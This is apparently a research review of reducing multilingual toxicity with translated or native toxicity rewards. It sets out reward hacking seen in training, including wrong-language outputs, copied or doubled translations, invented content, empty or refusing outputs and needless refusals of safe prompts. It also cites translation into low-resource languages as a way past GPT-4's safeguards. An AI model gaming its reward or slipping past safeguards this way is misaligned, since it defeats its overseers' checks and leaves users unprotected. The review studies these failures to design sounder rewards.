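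Accuracy and the share of responses in the right language were both reward terms and final measures. This overlap doesn't undermine the accuracy results, because the test questions were new and responses were checked against an answer key. The language measure is weaker evidence, because training and testing used the same language classifier and the same 70% threshold, so a response that was one quarter English could pass both times. Sutawika and colleagues also had the judge compare the finished models without a reference. It preferred the model trained with the reference-aided judge to the one trained on its own unaided verdicts, which suggests that the improvement was not specific to the judge that supplied the reward.

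The language term addresses a weakness that a translated toxicity reward would also have. If every output is translated into English before scoring, the classifier cannot detect which language the policy used, so a polite English reply to a Bengali prompt could earn full reward. In Sutawika and colleagues' experiment, training with only the three rule-based terms raised the share of responses in the right language from 82.1% to 96.1%.

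### Toxicity as the training target

*Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (2022) introduced Reinforce-Detoxify, which uses PPO to train English language models on a toxicity reward. Earlier detoxification methods had made models worse at writing about marginalised groups. To avoid this side effect, Reinforce-Detoxify used a reward model designed to reduce bias against mentions of social identities, and the paper reported better results than existing methods. If the reward is computed on translated text, a fair English classifier would not be enough to prevent the side effect, because the translator can turn a harmless mention of an identity into an insult.

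Wu, Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on the reward 1 − Perspective(y), and much of the field also uses Perspective for evaluation. A lower Perspective score after such training could mean that the model had become less abusive, or that it had learned to produce abuse that Perspective misses. Determining which had happened requires a different classifier or human readers.

*Safe at the Margins* (Lim, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) used such a separate classifier in a study of Singlish. It trained SEA-Lion, an 8-billion-parameter model for Southeast Asian languages, on prompts made from local forum and Reddit posts. For unsafe prompts, the preferred reply was a refusal written by GPT-4o and the rejected one was SEA-Lion's own unsafe reply. The training did not use a toxicity score as a reward. LionGuard, a toxicity classifier built for Singlish, then classified the trained models' replies to 12,500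 unsafe prompts that were not in the training data, and a refusal detector also checked replies to 12,500 safe ones.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, which imitates the preferred replies, with DPO and KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization). KTO needs only a label for each reply, rather than the pairs of replies DPO requires, so it could also learn from the safe prompts.

| Training | Toxic replies to unsafe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts | Refusals of safe prompts |
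|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.5% | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Supervised | 9.8% | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| KTO | 5.5% | 76.5% | 3.4% |
| DPO | 7.4% | 92.7% | 69.4% |
| Supervised, then KTO | 8.7% | 99.6% | 1.0% |

The last model's toxicity fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, a cut of 83%. Lim and colleagues describe the cut as 99%, and Lemofouet and colleagues repeat that figure, but it matches the model's refusal rate, not its reduction in toxicity.

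If the model refused 99.6% of the unsafe prompts and 8.7% of its replies were toxic, at least 8.3% of the replies must have been both refusals and toxic. Nearly all the remaining "toxic" replies were therefore refusals, according to the refusal detector. LionGuard may have reacted to refusals that repeated an offensive word from the prompt. The detector also counted replies that merely began like refusals, so some may have opened with "I can't" and then become abusive. The model is safer than its score indicates only in the first case, so people need to check some of the results even when a native scorer is independent of the training signal. On an English test with another classifier, the share of toxic outputs fell from 19.5% to 5.9%.

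The last column matters most for a translated toxicity reward because such a reward, like the Qwen3Guard reward used alone, does nothing to discourage needless refusals. The model trained with DPO on only unsafe prompts, for which refusing was always right, refused more than two thirds of the safe ones. Supervised training followed by KTO on the unsafe prompts alone led to refusals on 30.6% of safe prompts, compared with 1.0% when the training data also included safe prompts.

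### English-only preference tuning

The main alternative to a translated reward is the English-only DPO of Li and colleagues. The large drop in toxicity described earlier was for mGPT, the smallest of the six models they tested. The table again shows the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, averaged over 17 languages, for all six models. Perplexity measures how improbable the continuations were under another language model, mT5-XL, and a rise usually means less fluent text.

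| Model | Toxic before | Toxic after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3B) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7B) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1B) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya-23 (8B) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

For models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, between about a seventh and a quarter of the prompts still led to toxic text. Li and colleagues think the training method is the likely reason, because they updated every parameter in the two smallest models but under 2% in the others. If so, full training would narrow the gap. Until someone tests this, a translated reward for a model of this size has to achieve a lower toxicity rate than a baseline nearer 20% than 4%.

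Perplexity rose for every model, by 13% to 37%, but that may overstate the loss of fluency. The prompts were meant to provoke abuse, and the most predictable continuation of an abusive opening is more abuse. In one example, mGPT originally continued an English threat against gay people with another threat. After training, it switched to the style of a news report, with "she said, according to the release". The sentence is grammatical but unexpected there. Word variety also fell in the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models other than BLOOM. The larger BLOOM model did about as well as before training on three knowledge and reasoning tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

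In the final evaluation, Perspective scored the toxicity of each continuation in its own language. It was not used in the DPO training, so the models could not learn its errors by trial. Its errors still affect the results, however. Perspective can miss Hindi abuse, as the test cited by Hartmann and colleagues showed, so part of the weak result for Hindi could come from the scorer.

Li and colleagues also examined mGPT's neurons to find out why English training affected other languages. They trained a simple detector on English comments to find the direction in the model's internal representation that corresponds to toxicity. They then ranked the model's 196,608 neurons by how closely their outputs aligned with that direction. Of the top 100, 36 were active when the model responded to toxic English prompts. Many of these neurons make related words more likely in several languages. One makes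 words for sex more likely in English, Spanish, Russian and Italian.

Artificially reducing the activity of these 36 neurons cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. DPO training also made the same neurons less active in every language. The intervention is stronger evidence than the change in activity alone, because it shows that the neurons contribute to toxic output and are not just correlated with it.

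Punishing open insults could also suppress slurs that translation hides, for example through shared neurons. But the researchers found these neurons with an English detector, and a word like "kalar" has no English counterpart with which it could share a neuron. They did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity their training removed.

English-only tuning and a translated reward may therefore miss some of the same slurs. These slurs never appear in English-only tuning, so it doesn't directly train the model to use them more often. A translated reward can, as in the GRPO example where the slur was lost in translation.

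A translated reward is more likely to help where English-only tuning transfers poorly. Li and colleagues measured how accurately mGPT's internal representations matched 200 toxic prompts in each language with their English equivalents. This accuracy correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity from English-only tuning. The reductions were smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which also had the least training text in mGPT. English-only tuning is limited by the policy's own knowledge of the language, whereas a translated reward depends mainly on the translator's. mGPT may be weak in Korean and Czech, but good translators exist for both. Neither method helps much in a language that both the policy and the translator handle poorly.

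### Does English training transfer for other tasks?

Results from other tasks are mixed. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) found that GRPO training on English raised reasoning scores in all 18 languages tested. The gains averaged 2.1 points, ranging from 0.4 in Portuguese and Vietnamese to 6.1 in English. This suggests that a toxicity reward applied only to English outputs might also transfer to other languages, though reasoning and toxicity could behave differently.

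English reward models can also score text in other languages without translation. Li and colleagues cite *Reuse Your Rewards*, by Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, as evidence that this works for summarisation. This approach avoids translation errors, but for toxicity the model would have to detect abuse in a language where it was trained on no labelled examples. Li and colleagues also cite work in which preference tuning on mostly English data made models worse at answering questions in other languages.

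Refusing dangerous requests transfers less well across languages than avoiding toxic language does. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which translating harmful English requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for high-resource languages. GPT-4 is now old, but this difference between refusal and toxicity is a reason not to treat success at reducing toxicity as evidence of general safety, or the reverse.

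*MPO* (2025) tries to improve this kind of transfer by changing the training objective. As Lemofouet and colleagues describe it, the method works on the gap between the rewards for safe and unsafe responses across languages, and it outperformed standard RLHF and DPO on safety benchmarks. To check that the models remained useful, the researchers had GPT-4o score their answers from 1 to 10 in seven languages. For Swahili and Bengali, two lower-resource languages, GPT-4o had also translated the questions, which people then proofread, so the evaluation relied on GPT-4o's command of these languages for both translation and scoring.

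### Translated training data

In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) used translated training data to reduce toxicity in several languages because labelled data in those languages was scarce. They compared fine-tuning with methods that retrieve stored examples during generation, and examined how translation quality affected the results.

Pozzobon and colleagues also used translated data for evaluation, which makes their final measurement less independent than a test on original text. If a translator turned every strong English insult into a mild Korean one, the model would learn from mild insults and be tested on them too, so a good result would be weak evidence of how it handles the abuse that Korean speakers actually write. Texts translated from English also contain no slurs that exist only in Korean.

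Other studies that Lemofouet and colleagues review suggest that the quality of translated data matters more than the amount. Paul and colleagues translated preference data into Hindi with a 405-billion-parameter Llama model and used automatic quality checks to discard poor translations. Training on the remaining 40,000 examples worked at least as well as training on 200,000 unfiltered ones. Naively translated training data made LionGuard 2, a newer moderation classifier for Singapore, less accurate. CultureGuard adapts safety examples to each culture and has native speakers check them. A classifier trained on its data did better on non-English tests than one trained on translated English data.

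These results qualify the success of the Finnish classifier that Eskelinen and colleagues trained on translated comments. That classifier was compared with one trained only on English data, whereas LionGuard 2 and CultureGuard compared translated data with local or adapted examples. Translated data may be much better than no data in the target language but still worse than data from its speakers.

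## Reward hacking seen in training on translation and toxicity scores

Reward hacking is when a model scores well by exploiting flaws in its reward, without showing the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. No one has published a run of the full translate-then-score pipeline, so the evidence comes from training on each part separately. Researchers have seen reward hacking both in models trained on translation scores and in models trained against a toxicity classifier.

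### A translation score that ignored the language

The best-documented case is in *Mending the Holes*, a study of translation into and out of low-resource languages. These languages have few human translations to learn from, so the researchers used quality estimation as the reward, which scores a translation automatically from only the source sentence and the translation itself. Their estimator, MetricX, had agreed best with human ratings in a 2024 comparison. Its scores run from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

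GRPO training on the MetricX score alone raised the share of wrong-language translations by LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, an open multilingual model, from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX compares meaning across languages but does not check whether a translation is in the requested language. In one English-to-Chinese example, an English paraphrase of the source scored −0.66, better than the −3.70 for a Chinese translation with invented details. In some language directions, the model learned to repeat the source sentence, which earns a perfect score.

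Other outputs left out part of the source or added to it. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to write its translation twice. MetricX can also compare a translation with a human reference, and it treated the second copy as a reference. The small model repeated its translation in every case, while the 8-billion-parameter models never did.

The researchers added two checks to the reward. The first, word alignment, penalizes omissions and additions. An embedding model compares the words in context, and a source word and an output word count as aligned if they match closely enough in both directions. Precision is the share of output words that are aligned, and recall is the share of source words that are aligned. The alignment score is the harmonic mean of the two, multiplied by 20 and added to the MetricX score. If a ten-word sentence is translated into six words, all of them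 aligned, precision is 1 and recall is 0.6. The harmonic mean is 0.75, so the translation loses 5 of the 20 available points. A 20-word translation that covers the whole source but whose second half is invented has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, and loses 6.7 points.

The second check uses a language identifier, GlotLID, and assigns −25 to any output in the wrong language. Word alignment can teach a model to mix languages, because a word copied from the source aligns well with itself. GlotLID often missed such mixtures, so another program, MaskLID, masks the foreign segments to keep them from earning alignment points.

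The table shows the results for LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca. The two quality scores are for translation out of seven representative languages. spBLEU counts word fragments shared with a human translation. xCOMET is a neural metric, and the researchers gave outputs in the wrong language its minimum score.

| Training reward | Wrong language | Average length (tokens) | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
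| None | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.01 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |
| Human reference translations | 0% | 62.0 | – | – |

The fall to 40 tokens looks like omission, but the switch of language could also explain it, since English usually needs fewer tokens than other languages for the same content. In the third row, where only the language check was added, xCOMET rose by five points while spBLEU fell below its level before training, because the model padded its translations. A developer tracking only xCOMET, the neural metric, would have seen an improvement. The paper describes the full reward as best on both metrics, although the language check alone did slightly better on xCOMET.

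The wrong-language column is not independent evidence, because GlotLID was used both to count those outputs and to compute part of the reward. In the human evaluation, which is independent evidence, native speakers preferred the translations of the model trained with both checks in 42% of Azerbaijani–Portuguese comparisons and rated another 34% as ties. For English–Kannada, the figures were 51% and 39%.

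*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (2024) had already found the pattern seen with MetricX in training with another estimator, COMET-QE-DA. The reward rose while translation quality fell, and outputs in the wrong language or of the wrong length became more common. Once the researchers penalised those two errors directly, reward and quality rose together.

In both studies the policy was the translator, whereas in a translate-then-score reward the translator is a fixed part of the scorer. The studies therefore can't show how often a policy would find text that such a translator mishandles. But they show that a scorer built to compare meaning across languages can fail to detect which language a text is in, and that training can turn an occasional error the scorer misses into the policy's normal output.

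### High scores that a second judge did not confirm

In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Chat to translate colloquial Chinese video subtitles into English. Their reward model learned from pairs of translations, one by GPT-4o and one by the Qwen model before this training, and it scored GPT-4o's version higher 99.5% of the time. They used it as the reward for GRPO, with a KL penalty. The reward kept rising and translation length looked normal, but the model had started adding content that was not in the source. In one example, a speaker remarks that somebody's flexibility is still fine, and the translation adds two exclamations of approval. A language check would not have caught this failure, because the output was in English.

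GPT-4o also rated the translations during training. The gap in rated quality between the model's translations and GPT-4o's own first narrowed and then widened again, while the reward kept improving. The resulting translations were worse than those of a model trained only to imitate GPT-4o's translations.

The researchers blame the reward model's training data, in which the only weak translations came from the starting model and none came from the policy later in training. The reward model's 99.5% accuracy measured how well it told the starting model's translations from GPT-4o's. Retraining it on the policy's newer outputs helped at first. GPT-4o's rating of the translations' accuracy rose from 2.69 after the first round to 3.28 after the second, then slipped to 3.06 after the third. These ratings favour models that resemble GPT-4o, which also supplied the target translations. Similarly, testing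 a toxicity classifier only on human-written comments doesn't show how accurate it is on the policy's outputs.

Toxicity classifiers have failed in this way too, in training that pushed the score up instead of down. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write prompts that would provoke toxic replies from a chatbot, Llama-2-7b-chat. When a RoBERTa-based hate-speech classifier supplied the reward, the model produced prompts that scored well without provoking toxic replies. In four published examples, this classifier scored the exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while a second classifier, Llama Guard, scored them between 0.00 and 0.02. The chatbot had refused all four requests, which supports Llama Guard's scores. Lee and colleagues call this reward hacking but do not report how often it happened.

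### How a policy drifts without intending to

Sampling produces outputs that differ in language, length and wording. If one variant happens to score higher, the training update makes it more common in the next batch. All of these failures could arise this way, without the model understanding its scorer or intending to deceive it.

Language switching is a good example of the process because a program can count it. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) reports a training run in which the model could reason in any language. In the first pass through the data, 47% of its responses were in English and 42% in Chinese. By the second pass, 83% were in English.

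Li, Li and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*. They took a version of Qwen3-4B that reasoned in the requested language 99.4% of the time and trained it with PPO on competition mathematics in six languages. When the reward depended only on the correct answer, the share of reasoning in the requested language fell to 8.7%. In a second run, where the reward also included a language term, it was 99.8%, with nearly the same accuracy (60.1% against 60.5%). Reasoning in English probably earned more reward early in training because the starting model failed to finish 21.1% of its non-English solutions, compared with 3.2% of its English ones. Reasoning in English may also have been easy to relearn, since the released Qwen3-4B had reasoned almost entirely in English when asked in Spanish, French or Arabic.

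The first version of the language term was also flawed because it gave up to 0.3 for using the right language even if the answer was wrong. Wrong answers came to receive between 44% and 82% of all the reward. The researchers then gave the bonus only to correct answers. Abusive outputs could likewise receive a language bonus if it were simply added to a toxicity reward.

In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model for English and eight Indian languages on tasks whose rewards had no explicit criterion for language. When the answers to one prompt included both Latin and Indian scripts, those in Latin script earned 0.168 more reward on average. Most of the difference came from tasks that accept English field names and other machine-readable text. The script itself may not have caused the difference, since the answers also varied in content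 and correctness, but training reinforces whatever accompanies a high reward, whether or not it is the cause.

Training can also erode a behaviour when the scorer has access to it. In a later run, Raj and colleagues used a judge model that was given the whole answer, together with a KL penalty. In one language, the policy still lost two thirds of its score on a test of answering questions with an exact phrase from a given passage. They suspect that the judge scored fuller explanations higher than short quotations, but have not tested this.

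### Six openings in a translate-then-score reward

These results and the translation errors described earlier suggest six ways a policy could gain reward without becoming less toxic or while becoming less useful. The evidence from training is indirect for most of them.

| Opening | Stage that fails | Evidence from training | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untranslated words | The translator copies a word that the English classifier does not know | Inferred; translation models have learned to copy, but under a different reward | More non-English words in the translations |
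| Mixed or switched language | No stage checks the language | Seen in translation and reasoning | A smaller share of output in the prompt's language |
| Unusual spelling | The translator misreads a word or leaves it as it is | Inferred from human-written comments | More words missing from a dictionary of the original language |
| Fluent but unfaithful translation | The translator drops or softens the abuse | Inferred; seen only where the policy was itself the translator | Native scores stay level while English scores fall |
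| Truncated text | The translator or classifier ignores the end of a long output | Inferred | Longer outputs, with more toxicity towards the end |
| Empty or evasive outputs | The toxicity score is right, but the reward ignores usefulness | Seen with toxicity and safety classifiers | Shorter or repetitive outputs, and refusals of harmless requests |

Untranslated words and unusual spelling can both leave non-English words in the English translation. Names can too, so a developer would learn more from a rise in how often such words appear than from their frequency at any one time. Unusual spelling is less likely than untranslated words to appear unprompted, but training on prompts from forums where people disguise insults would make it more likely.

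Switching to English can make an answer useless to the person who asked without making it toxic. Mixed text is riskier, because a translator set to one source language may translate the other badly. Rewarding the right language does not fully prevent switching. Raj and colleagues gave another version of their model a reward for answering in the right script, but the share of output in that script still fell from 95.1% to 84.6% on one test of translated instructions.

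Unfaithful translation is the hardest to notice, because every metric that a training program usually records can look normal, as the reward and length did in *RIVAL*. The English text reads well and the classifier scores it correctly. Only a comparison with the original can reveal what the translation left out or softened. Word alignment is a weak substitute for a human reader here, because it would detect a missing clause but not an insult translated as a milder word, which would still align with the original.

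A translator may stop before the end of a long text, and a classifier may read only the opening, as Perspective did. In either case, abuse in the truncated part doesn't lower the reward. A developer can check for this by scoring the last part of each output separately.

The way empty outputs are scored matters more in training than in evaluation. *GLaM* (2021), Google's report on an early large language model, gave empty continuations a toxicity of 0.0 because Perspective requires some text to score. This is reasonable for evaluation, since an empty output isn't abusive. If training used the same convention, a policy that wrote nothing would receive the maximum reward of 1.

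Something close to this happened in one experiment in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), where a model trained against a toxicity classifier ended up typically writing the same neutral noun twice. The paper attributes this to a quirk of the classifier and the lack of any term to preserve fluency. Constant refusal, as in the model trained on Qwen3Guard alone, is the same kind of outcome, though the responses look more acceptable.

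### Whether the openings would stay unused

A policy would probably not make much use of abuse that disappears in translation. In translation training, the wrong output often scored higher than the right one. In one published case, for example, COMET-QE-DA rated an output in the wrong language above an error-free translation. But under a toxicity reward, clean text already earns nearly the maximum, so hidden abuse can usually only match it. By the earlier KL calculation, such abuse would then remain after training but not become much more common.

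Empty and bland outputs have a small advantage. A short refusal might score 0.00 for toxicity where a helpful answer scores 0.02, and GRPO magnifies small gaps because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Gaps of this size may be common. In one of the training tasks used by Raj and colleagues, 39% of the groups with any difference in reward had a standard deviation below 0.05. For that run they set a minimum divisor of 0.05, which limits the magnification.

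The KL penalty can be too weak to prevent language switching. *Mending the Holes* used one with a weight of 0.01, and the share of wrong-language outputs still rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. That change adds at least 2.1 to the KL divergence, which at this weight is a penalty of about 0.02, while GRPO advantages are typically around 1. Even at 0.04, the trl default cited earlier, the penalty would be only 0.08. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the switch, but it would also preserve more toxicity.

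The better argument is that the policy may rarely sample the outputs that exploit a flaw in the scorer. The language switch began from a common error. If 7.67% of the outputs sampled in training were in the wrong language, spread evenly across prompts, nearly half of all groups of eight contained at least one. A slur that the translator loses could be thousands of times rarer. The doubled translations were universal in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and absent from the larger ones, which also suggests that a flaw can go unused if the policy never samples the behaviour that triggers it. However, prompts chosen to provoke abuse would weaken this protection.

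Better translators would help with unusual spelling, copied words and softened insults, but not with slurs that have no English equivalent. They would not prevent language switching, and might make it harder to detect, because a translator that can handle any mixture of languages always gives the classifier fluent English. They also would not discourage empty or evasive answers. Language switching and empty or evasive answers have already appeared in related training, and are therefore the most likely to cause trouble in a first full experiment. Hidden abuse is less likely to spread, but it would do more harm if it did, and the training reward would not reveal it.

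## Ways to strengthen and audit the reward

The most direct remedy for abuse that disappears in translation is a second scorer that reads the original. A developer can keep the English score, add a native one and use whichever is higher:

r(y) = 1 − max(s_English(T(y)), s_native(y)).

If the translator drops a slur, the English classifier might give the translation a toxicity score of 0.1 while a native classifier gives the original 0.8. The English score alone would produce a reward of 0.9, but the combined reward would be 0.2. Averaging the two scores would produce a reward of 0.55. In the earlier GRPO group of two clean outputs, one openly toxic output and one with a hidden slur, the combined reward would change the advantage of the output with the hidden slur from +0.58 to −0.86.

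If the reward uses the maximum of the two toxicity scores, a toxic text goes undetected only when both scorers miss it. Assuming their errors are independent, if the English pipeline misses 30% of toxic texts and the native classifier misses 40%, both miss 0.30 × 0.40 = 12%. But a false flag from either scorer is enough to penalise a clean text. If the English pipeline wrongly flags 5% of clean texts and the native classifier 8%, together they flag 1 − 0.95 × 0.92 = 12.6%. The chance of at least one false flag in a group of eight clean outputs then rises from 34% with the English pipeline alone to 66% with both.

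Nobody has published a training run with this reward. The closest test is the reasoning experiment by Faisal and colleagues, in which a translated similarity score and a direct one worked better together than separately, although that run added the scores instead of taking the maximum. *UMM-RM* (2025) notes that combining reward models often increases the compute needed for training or scoring. Here, a small native classifier would add little to the compute already needed for translation.

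### When both scorers miss the same text

The 12% figure holds only if the two scorers' errors are independent, which is unlikely. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, together they miss 23% of toxic texts. If the native classifier misses everything the English pipeline misses, together they miss 30%, the same as the English pipeline alone. Most missed toxicity remains after training, as in the three-type example. If a tenth of the starting model's outputs are toxic, and missed outputs earn the same reward as clean ones, toxicity levels off at about 3.2% with the English pipeline alone. Adding the native classifier lowers that to 1.3% if errors are independent, but only to 2.5% if the correlation is 0.5 (leaving false flags aside).

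Classifiers trained on the same data can make the same mistakes. Two of the classifiers tested in *Translate, then Detect*, the English toxic-bert and a multilingual classifier for 102 languages, learned from Jigsaw's comments, so both could miss any kind of abuse that Jigsaw's annotators overlooked. A native classifier can also inherit the translator's weaknesses. *CREST* (2025) describes a multilingual safety classifier trained on examples machine-translated from English, and acknowledges that translation may lose cultural cues. Slurs such as "kalar" would probably be missing from its training data too. Even classifiers with separate training data will tend to miss the same texts when the insult is only implied.

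More scorers help less than their number suggests. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula for averaged scores. If *J* judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, they reduce error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. At a correlation of 0.5, two judges are worth 1.3 independent ones and ten are worth 1.8. No number of judges at that correlation is worth more than two.

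Training experiments with other rewards confirm that combining scorers has limits. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that groups of reward models reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because all the models in a group made similar errors. Groups worked better when their models came from different pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a reward from several evaluators rose more smoothly than one from a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy on a mathematics test fell. Two scorers with different base models and different sources of labels are therefore a better choice than five closely related ones.

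### Withholding the reward when translation fails

The reward should not depend on the score of a failed translation. Refusals are the easiest failure to detect, and translators fine-tuned for the task refuse less often. To catch other failures, a developer could run quality estimation on each translation and withhold the reward when the estimate is low. No published work has tested this proposal in toxicity training.

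The design has to specify how to handle the withheld outputs. If they receive zero reward, the policy learns to avoid text that is hard to translate, including dialect. If the program drops them from the group, training never penalises abuse that always fails the gate. A better fallback is to score those outputs with a native scorer alone.

Quality estimation is also weakest on the errors that matter most here. *Omnilingual MT* compared automatic metrics with human ratings and found that the metrics were too lenient when a translation got one key word wrong. In a Swedish sentence about cucumbers, the translation said tomatoes, and the metrics barely penalised it. They also overrated a Swedish translation that left out the informal "man" from "Sorry man". A translation that softens an insult usually makes a similar error, changing one word or the tone of an otherwise accurate sentence. For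 the best metric that needs no reference translation, the correlation with human ratings averaged 0.62 across the tested pairs of high-resource languages, but only 0.52 for translation from lower-resource languages into high-resource ones.

A stricter gate could check only for errors that change the meaning. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa, 2026) tested language models on this task for English-to-German translation. Its best fine-tuned model, GPT-4o mini, had Matthews correlation coefficients of 0.92 and 0.94 on two test sets, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect classification. On a third set, whose errors were subtler, it reached only 0.51. The third result is the most relevant to softened insults, though the reward needs translation into English, not from it. The word alignment used in *Mending the Holes* is no better at catching softened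 insults.

Using two translators and keeping the higher toxicity score would catch errors that only one of them makes. Kara-Isitt and colleagues' results suggest that such errors are common, since GPT-4o changed its labels about twice as often with one translator as with another. But the run described earlier would need 1,024 translations per update instead of 512, and neither translator could preserve a slur that has no English equivalent. Keeping the higher score would also count any insult that either translator invented.

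Improving a single translator with better instructions may take fewer resources. *Lost in Localization* (2025) translated a Singlish safety benchmark using verified examples, like those of Ge and colleagues, and expert checks at several stages. A training run could reuse the examples, but experts could not check every translation.

### Putting scores on the same scale

Taking the maximum of the two scores works properly only if both classifiers use similar scales. Suppose the native classifier typically gives clean text 0.35, while the English classifier gives clean translations 0.05. If the English classifier scores a mild insult 0.30, that score would have no effect on the reward, because the native score is already higher.

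The method that *Omnilingual MT* uses to compare toxicity across languages could correct this. It converts each score *s* to log-odds, ln(s/(1 − s)), and subtracts the classifier's average log-odds on non-toxic text in that language. In the example, aligning the two clean averages lowers the native log-odds by 2.3. This reduces a clean text's score from 0.35 to 0.05, as intended, but it also reduces a slur's score from 0.80 to 0.28. Calibration therefore requires labelled toxic text in each language as well as clean text, so that a developer can check that serious abuse still gets a high score.

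Cut-offs also need calibration for each language. *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026) reports that the best threshold for recognising reclaimed slurs differed between English, Spanish and Italian. Calibration matters less for GRPO with a single scorer, because an error shared by every output in a group cancels out. It is necessary when the reward combines scorers, uses a fixed threshold or compares outputs in different languages.

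Calibration also cannot fix a classifier that ranks texts badly. OmniTOX, the 1,600-language classifier from the same project, is an obvious candidate for the native scorer, but its AUC ranged from 0.664 to 0.972 across 30 languages. Nobody has measured its AUC in the other 1,570 or so languages. OmniTOX also scores one sentence at a time, so it can miss abuse that depends on the previous sentence.

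### Requiring the language of the prompt

A language check stops the policy from earning reward by switching to English. The simplest version multiplies the toxicity reward by 1 if the output is in the prompt's language and by 0 otherwise. Unlike an added bonus, this never gives abusive text extra reward for being in the right language.

Multiplying the toxicity reward by a language check can still reinforce abuse early in training. Suppose a policy answers a Bengali prompt with seven polite replies in English and one abusive reply in Bengali. The English replies earn 0 and the abusive one earns 0.1, so GRPO gives the abusive reply an advantage of +2.65. The training program should skip groups that contain no acceptable reply in the right language, or the developer should start from a model that already replies reliably in that language.

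*GRPO Beyond English* tested rewards for using a target language on nine models and 11 training languages, with tasks that had checkable answers. It gave the language reward only for correct answers, and targeted a language other than English only if at least 2.5% of the starting model's reasoning was already in that language. After training, 94.9% of outputs used the rewarded language for prompts in the training languages.

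Models rewarded for reasoning in the prompt's language scored between 1.3 and 4.1 percentage points lower on average, depending on the model, than models rewarded for reasoning in English. The gap was larger for Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than for French, Chinese, Japanese or German. Some combinations did much worse. For example, Gemma 3 4B got worse at easy mathematics when trained to reason in Bengali, but improved when trained on the same prompts to reason in English.

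These losses come from controlling the language of the reasoning, which a toxicity reward doesn't need to do. A developer could let the model reason in English and check only the language of the final answer. The user needs the answer in their own language, so a polite English reply is not a fair baseline for measuring the loss.

### Rewarding useful and fluent answers

A reward based only on toxicity gives a short refusal at least as much as a helpful answer. Multiplying that reward (1 − toxicity) by a helpfulness score *h* between 0 and 1 favors the helpful answer. For example, a refusal with a toxicity score of 0 and *h* = 0.1 earns 0.10, while a helpful answer with a toxicity score of 0.02 and *h* = 0.8 earns 0.78. The Qwen Team's training with Qwen3Guard shows that developers can add a helpfulness term, though it used a native safety classifier. A similar term could reward an output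 for keeping the meaning of a reference answer, but only for prompts that have one.

A model that judges helpfulness may write the target language badly. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) tested whether training with such a judge makes the policy less fluent. They took an 11-billion-parameter model already trained on Norwegian text, fine-tuned it briefly on 1,000 English conversations and then applied reinforcement learning with Norwegian prompts. The judge, Mistral Nemo 12B, graded general quality using an English reference answer. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same model on machine-translated Norwegian answers.

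Five native speakers compared the models' outputs on 100 prompts without being told which model wrote what. The reinforcement-learning model won 67.5% of comparisons with the model trained on translations (counting ties as half) and 91.8% of those with the judge. Across eight different judges, the judge's fluency had almost no correlation with the policy's (0.067). The judges scored from 39 to 84 on an automatic fluency scale, while every policy scored between 92 and 94.

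Samuel and colleagues attribute this to the source of the training text. In reinforcement learning the policy learns only from its own outputs, so the judge's clumsy Norwegian never enters the training data. Starting from a model fine-tuned on translated text lowered the final fluency score from 94.2 to 91.0. A translate-then-score reward should have the same advantage, because the policy never imitates the English translation sent to the classifier.

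The finding does not extend to judges that misunderstand the language, since all eight answered between 86% and 92% of questions correctly on a Norwegian reading test. If the translation drops a slur, the classifier misunderstands the text, and the policy's fluency cannot fix that. Norwegian also had good pretrained models, which many low-resource languages lack.

### Multilingual reward models as a replacement

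A multilingual reward model would remove translation from the scoring step. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) presents such models, trained on 72 languages. Each takes a text and written criteria, reasons about them and returns a score or a preference. On RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test, the 14-billion-parameter version reached an F1 of 90.2, compared with 78.4 for Qwen3-14B, the model it started from.

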